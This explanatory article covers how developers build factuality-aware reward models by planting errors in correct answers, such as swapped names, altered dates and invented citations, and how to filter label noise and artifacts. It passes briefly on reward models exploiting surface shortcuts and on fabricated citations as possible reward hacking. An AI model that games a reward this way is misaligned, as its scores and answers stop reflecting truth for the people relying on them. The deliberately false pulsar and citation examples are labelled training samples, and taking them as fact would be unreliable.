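# Training factuality-aware reward models on hallucinated facts and fabricated citations

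## Reward models, factual errors and manufactured negatives

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a program has marked one answer as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). They then use the scores to train a language model, called the policy. A factuality-aware reward model gives lower scores to answers that contain false or unsupported statements. Training one requires pairs in which the rejected answer is worse because of a factual error. Such pairs are scarce, so developers often make them by taking a sound answer and changing a name or a number, inventing a source, or adding an unsupported claim.

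Hallucination is still a large problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions of 100 right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. In November, the top two places for accuracy went to Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Models that know more evidently don't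 always guess less, and a model can also improve much more on one measure than the other. In an earlier measurement, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly.

### Learning a score from pairs

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The formula turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response is the better one:

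$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give as the standard form:

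$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)}\right)\right]$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore change the weights much more than pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, which have very little effect.

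The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so no particular score means "true". The loss also doesn't specify why one answer is better. The reward model can lower it by using any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, including accuracy, length or phrasing, and this causes most of the difficulties with manufactured errors.

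Developers use the finished score mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this can drive the policy towards a narrow set of answers that happen to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

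$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The other use, best-of-N, leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user gets the one with the top score.

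Reranking answers with a reward model and training against it with reinforcement learning can both make a large difference. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions and backs each answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. On 115 factual questions, human raters judged the system's first answer both plausible and supported by its quote 50% of the time without reinforcement learning. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised that to 80%. Reinforcement learning raised the first answer to 61%, but the best of 64 from that policy reached only 75%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the gap between 80% and 75% may be noise, though Menick and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that reinforcement learning had made the policy's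 answers more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

### What ordinary preferences reward

A reward model learns to favour true answers only if its training pairs favour them, and ordinary pairs do so weakly. Raters comparing two answers about an unfamiliar subject can see at once which reads better, but to find out which is right they have to check each claim. Rating tasks seldom ask for that, and some forbid it. When Menick and colleagues had raters compare GopherCite's answers with ones that people had written on Reddit, they told the raters not to open the cited pages and that convincing answers are better. The raters' choices often depended on how an answer was organised. One remarked that it was hard to pick the more credible answer when both seemed to give much the same information in different words.

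*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about Australia's capital to show how preference labels can favor factual errors. A rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, the country's "largest and most iconic city", to the correct answer, "Canberra". Training on that pair teaches a reward model to score the wrong answer above the correct one.

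Chaduvula and colleagues' experiment suggests that the harm is real. They trained seven open-weight models on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose in five of the seven models, including from 18% to 24% for Qwen2-7B and from 10% to 14% for Gemma-2-2B. It fell in the two models with the highest starting rates, both above 40%. The researchers attribute the increases to labels that reward fluency and confidence. That explanation is likely, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. The labels came from model judges as well as people, some of the increases are small (7.2% to 8.0% for Qwen2.5-14B), and a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded all the answers.

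### Manufacturing the rejected response

The obvious remedy is to pair correct answers with falsehoods that language models produce by themselves, but these are laborious to collect. Someone has to check many claims that turn out to be correct to find the errors, and has to judge each claim accurately. Even automated labelling loses data. For the factuality part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge every answer independently and kept only the answers on which both agreed.

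Developers who plant an error in an answer can label it automatically, because they know where it is and what text it replaced. They can also choose how many errors of each kind to make. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model insert plausible but incorrect claims into correct answers to balance the true and false responses in their training pairs. Developers can also leave the rest of the answer unchanged, which produces a hard negative, a rejected response that closely resembles the good one and ideally differs only in the intended flaw.

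Take the question "Who discovered the first pulsar, and which paper announced it?" A pulsar is a spinning neutron star whose beam sweeps past the Earth and registers as regular radio pulses. Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then Jocelyn Bell and a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed the first one in 1967 in the chart recordings of a new radio telescope. The paper appeared in *Nature* in February 1968 with five authors: Antony Hewish, who was her supervisor, then Bell, John Pilkington, Paul Scott and Robin Collins. A short correct answer and four manufactured rejections might look like this:

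| Version | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1967. Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968). | Nothing |
| Swapped name | **Vera Rubin**, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1967. Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968). | Another astronomer replaces the discoverer |
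| Changed number | Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in **1965**. Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968). | The year is two years too early |
| Invented source | Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1967. Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in **"Periodic Radio Emission from a Compact Star in Vulpecula" (*Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, 1968)**. | A made-up title in a real journal replaces the real paper |
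| Added claim | Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1967. **She kept the first chart recording pinned above her desk.** Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968). | A detail with no evidence behind it joins a correct answer |

If the swap had replaced Bell Burnell with Hewish, labeling the edited sentence false would have been arguable, because Hewish led the project and shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in the discovery. Editing rules exist largely to avoid such cases.

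### Early reward models for sourced answers

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references so that raters could judge its accuracy more easily. OpenAI then used a reward model trained on human preferences to choose among its answers. GopherCite followed in March 2022. Of the 33,242 comparisons used to train its reward model, 5,817 were manufactured from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. FEVER's claims are themselves altered Wikipedia sentences, which people labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

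Menick and colleagues converted these FEVER claims into pairs in several ways. The simplest put a claim into a template such as "Is it true that…?" and paired a "yes" with a "no", both with the same Wikipedia quote. FEVER's label determined which answer counted as better. Another method had a language model turn the claim into an open question, then compared the claim with its direct negation. In other pairs, the answers were identical, but one had a genuine quote and the other had a fake quote made from random sentences, so only the quote distinguished them and the reward model had to use it. The team rated 50 of the fabricated comparisons by hand and agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time, so about one label in eight was wrong or debatable. It is unknown how much the fabricated pairs helped, because the published ablations vary the size of the language model and the number of answers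 to choose from but never remove the FEVER data.

### False, unsupported and unfaithful

The four bad pulsar answers are bad in more than one sense. The claims that Rubin discovered the first pulsar and that the year was 1965 are false. The line about the chart recording could conceivably be true, but the *Nature* paper neither confirms nor contradicts it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detection differ, classifies statements as supported, contradicted or undetermined by the available evidence. An unsupported claim in this sense is an undetermined one. A claim's category can change when the evidence changes, but whether the claim is false does not depend on the evidence available. The line about the chart recording, for example, would change category if the evidence included an interview in which Bell Burnell mentioned it.

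The choice of evidence also matters. Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer can have one without the other. If a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly dates the discovery to 1968, a summary that gives the correct year, 1967, is factual but unfaithful to the article.

GopherCite shows how often an answer can be supported by a source without being true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported by the quote, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, since hardly any web page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow,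 and an answer without a quote could not count as supported. A reward model trained on support from a source will accept such an answer. One that treats every unsupported claim as false will penalize correct statements whose evidence was missing from the documents supplied.

### Injected and natural errors

All four pulsar errors are injected errors, meaning that someone put them there on purpose. A natural error is one that a language model makes while trying to answer normally. If that model is the policy being trained, the error is also an on-policy error. Belikova and Rykov describe an intermediate class, in which the model produces the falsehoods itself but the experimenter has made them likely, for example by withholding the document that the question depends on. Some of the inaccurate answers in *RewardBench 2* are ordinary failures, and others come from models that Malik and colleagues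 had instructed to make subtle factual mistakes.

A reward model has to catch natural errors, but much of its training data may consist of injected ones. A natural error is text to which the policy assigned a fairly high probability. It tends to fit its surroundings, and it occurs where the policy's knowledge is limited. An injected error occurs wherever the editing rule or instruction put it, often on a fact the policy would have got right. If an edit replaces Jocelyn Bell Burnell with Vera Rubin as the Cambridge student in 1967, any model trained on text about either astronomer can easily catch it. A wrong middle author on an obscure paper is much harder to catch and much closer to the errors language models make.

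A reward model can also lower its loss by using any difference between chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to factuality. In the added-claim version of the pulsar answer, the rejected text is longer than the chosen one. If every pair of that kind shares this trait, a reward model can order them all correctly by preferring the shorter answer, without using any facts about pulsars. Such a trace of the manufacturing process is called an artifact. Length is the most visible one, but a reward model could also use the habitual phrasing of the model that wrote the false versions. Belikova and Rykov warn that synthetic benchmarks may reflect such artifacts and that success on them may not carry over to natural failures. Their warning is about testing detectors, and they base it on how the benchmarks are built rather than on a measured loss in transfer. It applies at least as strongly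 to training, because training favours any shortcut that lowers the loss, and the policy is later optimised against whatever the reward model learned.

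## Changing names, numbers and relations in a true answer

The simplest way to make a hard negative is to change one fact in a correct answer. With the pulsar answer, it goes like this:

1. Start from an answer whose claims someone has checked: here the discoverer, her position and university, the year, and the details of the paper.
2. Mark the spans that could change. These are people (Jocelyn Bell Burnell, Antony Hewish), places and institutions (Cambridge), dates (1967, 1968), quantities, and relations, meaning who did what to whom.
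3. Pick one span and a replacement for it, such as 1965 for 1967.
4. Rewrite the sentence so that it stays grammatical, and change every other mention of the same thing. If a man replaces Bell Burnell, a later "she" has to become "he".
5. Check that the new answer is false, and false only in the intended place.

An edit can change a relation while keeping every name. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines a relation error as a wrong verb, preposition or adjective, as in a sentence where Lionel Messi acquires the football club Paris Saint-Germain. If the pulsar answer mentioned that Hewish supervised Bell Burnell, the edit would make Bell Burnell his supervisor. A reward model cannot catch that by checking which names belong with pulsars. Such errors are uncommon in practice, though. In answers from a 2023 version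 of ChatGPT, the paper's annotators classed 4.7% of the errors as relation errors and 42.7% as wrong entities (names, dates and the like).

### From swap rules to language-model editors

Many of these edits go back to FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a sentence agrees with a news article. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had no labelled data to train it on, so they took sentences from articles and altered them by rule:

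| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another name from the same article |
| Number swap | Replaces a number or date with another from the article |
| Pronoun swap | Replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, such as "his" with "your" |
| Negation | Adds or removes "not" after an auxiliary verb |
| Noise | Duplicates or deletes random words |

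The code that Kryściński and colleagues released also has a swap for dates. Noise, unlike the other operators, does not make a sentence count as false. The researchers added it to both correct and incorrect examples to make the classifier robust to clumsy text. They also translated sentences into another language and back, and labelled the paraphrases correct. FactCC therefore could not succeed by classifying every altered sentence as false, and the same precaution would suit a reward model.

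The rules produced about a million examples, half of them false. On sentences from real summarisation systems, FactCC reached 74% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. The same network trained on FEVER reached 52%, barely better than guessing. But the rules were crude. For example, the entity swap put people, places and institutions in one group, so it turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Many of the errors FactCC missed were common-sense errors, which Kryściński and colleagues found hard to express as rules.

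Later methods use language models to make the edits. *CLIFF* (2021), a training method for summarisers, still used swaps but also blanked out a name or relation and had a model fill the gap, so that an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" became one found dead in London. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, had InstructGPT write down the planned change before rewriting the sentence, which encouraged small edits. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert six types of error one at a time, with tags around each deletion and insertion marking where the error was.

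*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, the HaluCheck benchmark. A program tags the names and numbers, and three open-weight models from different developers write replacements at three levels of subtlety. An obvious edit turns an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian one formed in 1985, while a subtle edit changes a song's total run from 29 weeks to 28. All three models must approve an edit before it enters the dataset, and a hand check of 100 English texts found about 98% of the edits valid.

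Language models also make changes that nobody requested. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, asked GPT-4o to alter one fact per sentence in travel texts. In one case it changed only a price, from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. But it also turned a "cozy 1-bedroom vacation home steps to" One World Trade Center into a spacious 3-bedroom apartment miles away, making four changes instead of one. A word-by-word comparison of the two texts would catch these extra changes, and any pair that differs outside the marked span could then be dropped.

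### Choosing the replacement

The replacement determines how much a reward model must know to order the pair. Suppose the edit replaces Jocelyn Bell Burnell:

| Choice of replacement | Example | What could suffice to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Any entity at random | Portugal | Countries are not graduate students |
| Random entity of the same type | Serena Williams | Tennis players do not belong in answers about pulsars |
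| Same type, field and similar fame | Vera Rubin | Rubin finished her doctorate in the 1950s and was not a Cambridge student |
| The wrong answer a model finds most probable | Antony Hewish | Who first noticed the signal, if that settles who "discovered" the pulsar |

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these policies by replacing answers inside short passages. Human graders found 16% of different-type replacements fluent, 84% of random same-type replacements, and 98% of same-type replacements within a chosen range of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The original passages also scored 98%. Matching popularity also stops a reward model from learning that the better-known name is usually right, or usually wrong. But it does not ensure that the new name fits the subject. One of the paper's edits has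 John Wayne guarding the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, so a developer has to match field and period separately.

Harder negatives seem to teach more. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a text encoder trained to tell apart answers that differ in their facts. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The untrained encoder scored 0.679. Training with answers to other questions as negatives raised this to 0.705, and training with wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Answers to different questions often differ in topic, so the encoder could separate them without learning about the facts. Same-type swaps can also be too easy. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, Lee, Park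 and colleagues (2022) trained correction systems on random same-type swaps, and the systems fixed about 91% of planted errors but at most 9 of 62 real ones.

A developer can find a model's most probable wrong answer by sampling many answers to the question, or by having the model rank candidates for the blanked-out span, and then removing the true one. Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, did something similar for knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Chopin, occupation, pianist". They kept replacements that had the right type, ranked in a model's top ten and produced a fact that was not in the database, such as "conductor" as Chopin's occupation. They then labelled the candidates by hand, because a fact missing from a database may still be true.

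The hand labelling matters more as the replacements get harder. *HaSa* (2023), which presents a method for training models on knowledge graphs, reports a test that hid 30% of the known facts and then generated false ones. Far more of the "false" facts were actually hidden true ones when the test favoured hard replacements than when it chose them at random. Hewish is a similar case, because the part he played in the discovery makes his name probable but also leaves the label arguable.

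Relations that allow only one answer reduce this risk. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of birthplace, where a person is born in exactly one city, so any other city is wrong. In the pulsar answer, dates are safer to edit than credit, because a paper has one year of publication but a discovery can have several discoverers. However, if every edited year is earlier than the true one, a reward model can learn to score later years higher, and if edits turn exact figures into round ones, it can learn to score exact figures higher. Changing numbers in both directions and keeping their precision removes both cues.

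### How edits fail

Some edits leave the answer true, such as changing "Jocelyn Bell Burnell" to "Jocelyn Bell" or "at Cambridge" to "in England". The reward model then learns from a correct statement marked as worse. A list of each entity's other names catches the first kind of edit. To catch others, Muhlgay and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They generally kept an edit only if the model gave it a probability above 0.6 of contradicting the original. When checked by hand, 97% to 98% of the kept edits were false.

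An altered sentence can contradict the original without being false. For example, an inference model may well treat "Hewish discovered the first pulsar" as a contradiction of the sentence about Bell Burnell. A judge with the source document is a better filter for such cases. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating what a language model knows, has a judge score the rejected answer's accuracy from 0 to 1, and counts the answer as wrong only if it scores below 0.5.

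Judges miss small changes too. In an example from *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted 11777 as the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York. The correct code is 11779. The place and the wrong number never occurred together in a large text collection, so counting how often they did exposed the error. The same count could serve as a cautious filter for edits, keeping a replacement only if it never occurs with the subject. This filter would reject Hewish, because that name does occur with its subject. A count of zero doesn't prove that a replacement is false, since obscure true facts may also be absent from the collection.

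Other edits introduce a false statement but also make the answer contradict itself. If an edit moves the pulsar's discovery to 1969 but leaves the announcement in 1968, a reward model can reject the answer by comparing the two dates, without using any outside facts about pulsars. Muhlgay and colleagues give the example of a couple who marry in 2010 and, after the edit, divorce in 2009. When they checked edits by hand, 13% to 16% were not self-consistent, and their automatic filters did not test for this. A suitable filter gives a judge the edited answer without the question or source and asks whether any two statements conflict.

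Implausible replacements such as "coach Bordeaux" usually make the text less probable to a language model. Muhlgay and colleagues dropped an edit if its average log-probability per token fell more than 0.2 below the original's. Qiu and colleagues compared perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text, and found 12.14 for edited English texts against 11.05 for clean ones, a drop of about 0.09 in average log-probability. They take the similarity as a sign that the edits are not visibly unnatural. But the averages can be this close even if the edited text is nearly always the less probable one in its pair, in which case a reward model can order the pairs by fluency. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that has learned a fact should find the false version less likely. A small model with little factual knowledge, such as the GPT-2 Small that Muhlgay and colleagues used, is therefore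 better for this check than a large one.

Finally, the chosen answer may already contain an error. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, point out that swap methods assume the original text is sound. They cite an estimate that 75% of the reference summaries in XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, are noisy or non-factual. An error outside the edited span appears in both answers, so its effect on the score difference largely cancels. But if the error is inside the span, the pair trains the reward model to prefer it, as when the original gives the wrong year, 1965, and the editor changes it to 1967.

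This failure shows up when a judge given evidence rates the rejected answer above the chosen one. Chaduvula and colleagues swap the labels whenever the chosen answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one does not. When the judge is unreliable, dropping the pair is safer, because losing a good pair does less harm than reversing its labels.

Filters can also be too lenient overall. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of hallucination detectors, used GPT-4o both to insert errors and to check them, and 82% of the edits passed. When two people reviewed 1,240 of the edits that passed, only 66% met every requirement. One requirement was matching the intended error type, so the other 34% were not necessarily true statements. The result suggests that a model should not be the only judge of its own edits.

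### What the remaining bad labels do

Suppose 100 of 1,000 edited answers remain true. A judge removes 80 of them and wrongly removes 45 of the 900 false ones. That leaves 875 pairs of original and edited answers, of which 20, or 2.3%, have a true edit marked as worse. If harder replacements raise the number of true edits from 100 to 300, a judge with the same error rates leaves 725 pairs, of which 60, or 8.3%, are mislabeled in this way.

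Even if only 2.3% of the pairs are bad, they can have a large effect on training. A reward model that scored answers only by their facts would give both answers in a bad pair the same score, for a loss of 0.69. If it scored the true answer 4 points higher in each good pair, the loss there would be 0.018. The 20 bad pairs would then contribute 13.9 to the total loss and the 855 good ones 15.5, so the bad pairs would account for 47% of the total. The model can lower its loss on the bad pairs by relying on artifacts but not by knowing more facts, so training pushes it towards artifacts.

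Reversed labels, where the rejected answer is really the better one, have a different effect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed and the reward model cannot tell which, the loss is lowest when the chosen response leads by

$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The lead shrinks from 3.9 points when 2% of labels are reversed to 2.2 at 10% and 0.4 at 40%. The model still learns the right order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a low overall error rate can hide a category where most labels are wrong. If 2% of labels are reversed in 900 date edits and 60% in 100 edits about who deserves credit, only 7.8% of all labels are wrong, yet the model learns the wrong order for credit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss whose flip rate depends on the example, unlike earlier corrections that assume one rate for every pair. For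 manufactured errors, a simpler precaution is to check a sample of each edit type by hand.

### Testing for artifacts

Before training the reward model, a developer can train a much weaker classifier on the same pairs, without the information needed to check the facts. One version gets only surface statistics, such as length, rare words and punctuation. Another gets only the edited span, for example "Vera Rubin" or "Jocelyn Bell Burnell", without the question or the rest of the answer. Both should score close to chance, which is 50% for picking the chosen response from a pair. If either does better, the data contains a cue that the reward model could also use.

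Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested whether a classifier could separate right options from wrong ones using only surface statistics. The data came from GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice training questions in which the right option is original text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The classifier used five statistics, including the share of rare words and the variation in word length. Its AUROC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, only slightly above chance, and 0.416 on programming questions, which is below chance. In all ten programming questions that Xin inspected, the wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as "<" changed to ">". Xin attributes the low score to the options being nearly identical.

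However, a classifier should score about 0.5 on near-identical options, and a simpler one did score 0.503. The more flexible classifier may have scored 0.416 because options from the same question were split between the training and test data. It could then match a test option to its near-twin in the training data and give it the twin's label, which would often be wrong. Minimal edits are especially prone to this problem, so all versions of an answer should be kept together in either the training or the test data.

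Xin also tested whether a language model trained on the questions exploits the trace, and found no sign of it. This is weak evidence, because training lasted only 60 steps and the models answered just 19% to 23% of four-option questions correctly on the test versions that Xin compared, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained for longer might still learn to use the trace as a shortcut.

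The span-only test can fail even when every edit looks natural. If replacements come from a list of famous scientists, famous names will be wrong more often than right. If true answers give full names and replacements are shorter, as when Vera Rubin replaces Jocelyn Bell Burnell, length reveals which answer is true. A developer can remove the first cue by shuffling the true names among questions of the same kind, so that each name is right as often as it is wrong. Each group of names must be narrow, such as astronomers active in the 1960s, or the replacements become easy to reject by topic. Length is also a reason to prefer replacements to additions and deletions, and it is why replacements made up the largest share of the rejected answers in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how models compare two narratives.

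It helps to fix a threshold in advance. For *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, the researchers decided that a surface classifier would reveal an exploitable shortcut if it beat always guessing the more common label by 5 percentage points. The classifier's margin was 4.6 points, so the benchmark narrowly passed.

Surface statistics may miss an editor model's habitual phrasing. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, tests whether detectors rely on such phrasing by training them on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B and testing them on errors from Mistral and Llama models. On the main measure of the first task, scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors apparently did not depend much on Qwen's phrasing. However, all three editors used the same error categories and procedure, so a detector that had learned to recognize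 traces of those would also pass the test.

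## Inventing and corrupting citations

A citation can be wrong because the work does not exist as described or because it does not support the statement. The first error is unusually easy to check for, since Crossref, a registry of publications, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for them, cover most recent academic papers. A program can look up a reference and compare its title, authors and year with the record. A developer who corrupts a reference can use the same lookup to confirm that the result is wrong.

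Made-up references are harder to detect without a lookup, because they need only a plausible title, a few surnames, a journal and a year, and these don't have to contradict each other. Their text may still differ from that of real references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models for references in four academic fields and searched three databases for the 69,557 they returned. A classifier that saw only the text of each reference separated those with a match from those without at an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 for models whose references it had not trained on. Some of that performance may reflect which works the databases cover. When a model with web search rechecked 75 of the references counted as hallucinated, 8 turned out to be real.

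### Three kinds of bad reference

The pulsar question asks which paper announced the discovery, so its answer depends on a reference. Each kind of failure needs a different check:

| Kind | Reference | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hewish, Bell, Pilkington, Scott and Collins, "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source", *Nature*, 1968 | |
| Nonexistent work | Hewish and Bell, **"Periodic Radio Emission from a Compact Star in Vulpecula"**, *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, 1968 | Search for the paper and find nothing |
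| Real work, wrong details | Hewish, Bell, Pilkington, Scott and **Cole**, "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source", *Nature*, 1968 | Find the paper and compare every field |
| Real work that does not support the claim | Pilkington, Hewish, Bell and Cole, "Observations of some further Pulsed Radio Sources", *Nature*, 1968 | Know what the paper contains |

The last paper is real and its citation details are all correct, but it reports later pulsars, not the first. Cole co-wrote it, so the name is a tempting replacement for Collins in the row above.

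Researchers disagree about when a wrong detail makes a citation fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a real paper cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated. Other benchmarks count a wrong year as a hallucination. The choice matters for training because a preference pair marks one answer as worse without recording how much worse, whether the error is a wrong year or an invented paper. To train the reward model to treat an invented paper as the more serious error, a developer can add pairs in which an answer with a wrong year is chosen over one with an invented paper.

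### Corrupting one field at a time

The most detailed scheme for corrupting references comes from Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, which presents a citation checker called CiteTracer. It sorts references into 12 codes, where R stands for real, P for potential (a case that someone should check by hand) and H for hallucinated. To test the checker, the researchers took genuine references from computer science and altered them with a separate operation for each code:

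| Code | What differs | How they made it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Nothing | Left the reference alone | 338 |
| R2 | Formatting | Abbreviated the venue, cut first names to initials or changed capitals | 342 |
| R3 | Length of the author list | Kept the first author and added "et al." | 343 |
| P1 | Form of an author's name | Used a nickname or another transliteration | 91 |
| P2 | Type of source, such as a blog post | Made none | 0 |
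| P3 | A minor detail that no database records | Made up a volume, page range, publisher or location | 180 |
| H1 | Title | Changed a word, paraphrased it or invented one on the same topic | 200 |
| H2 | Authors | Added, dropped or invented names | 198 |
| H3 | Venue | Chose another plausible journal or conference | 197 |
| H4 | Year | Moved it by one to five years | 195 |
| H5 | Identifier | Used one that leads nowhere or to a different paper | 200 |
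| H6 | A minor detail that a database does record | Made up a conflicting value | 166 |

A language model proposed each new value, and a program made sure that only the permitted field changed. The team then compared each altered reference with its original again and discarded failures. After this and the other checks, 2,450 of 3,100 references remained. The R2 and R3 operations are worth copying for a reward model because, like FactCC's paraphrases, they change the text without making it wrong. The year operation needs more care because many computer science papers come out as a preprint one year and in a conference the next, so changing the year by one can give the correct date for another version.

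CiteTracer splits a reference into fields, then searches for the work. It starts with stored records and any links in the reference, and tries eight academic databases and the open web only if necessary. Fixed rules compare the fields with what the search found, and language models judge the unclear cases. CiteTracer correctly classified 97.55% of the synthetic references as real, potential or hallucinated, and assigned the right code to 97.10% when R1 to R3 are counted as one code.

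Li and colleagues also collected 957 fabricated citations from papers that two conferences had rejected without review for containing them. CiteTracer marked 929 of these (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as potential, so none passed as real. This set contains no correct references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In the synthetic set, CiteTracer marked 34 of 1,023 correct references as hallucinated. That rate is low, but if one reference in 100 were fake, it would produce about 33 false alarms for every 10 fakes. A developer who used such a checker to label ordinary answers would need to verify the references it marked as hallucinated.

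The real fabrications also had more errors per reference. CiteTracer assigned an average of 2.24 different error codes to each reference it marked as hallucinated, whereas every synthetic H reference has exactly one wrong field by design. The true average for language models' errors may well be lower than 2.24, because conference chairs are unlikely to reject a paper over a single wrong year. Still, the difference matters for training. If only one field is wrong, the others still match a real paper, and a reward model that has memorized that paper can identify the wrong field. It can't have memorized an invented paper, so it has to give the citation a low score without doing the same to every genuine paper it hasn't memorized.

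CiteTracer performs well on both sets because it looks up references. A developer therefore can't infer from its results whether a closed-book reward model trained on single-field errors would catch invented papers.

### Fabrications in accepted papers

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives a rough idea of how real fabrications are made up. The sample consists of 100 citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, had flagged them automatically and then had people confirm each one. Ansari sorted them by hand:

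| Main error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars, in a real journal that never published the article |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | The authors of a real 2020 paper with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier of an unrelated paper | 4 | A working preprint number that leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
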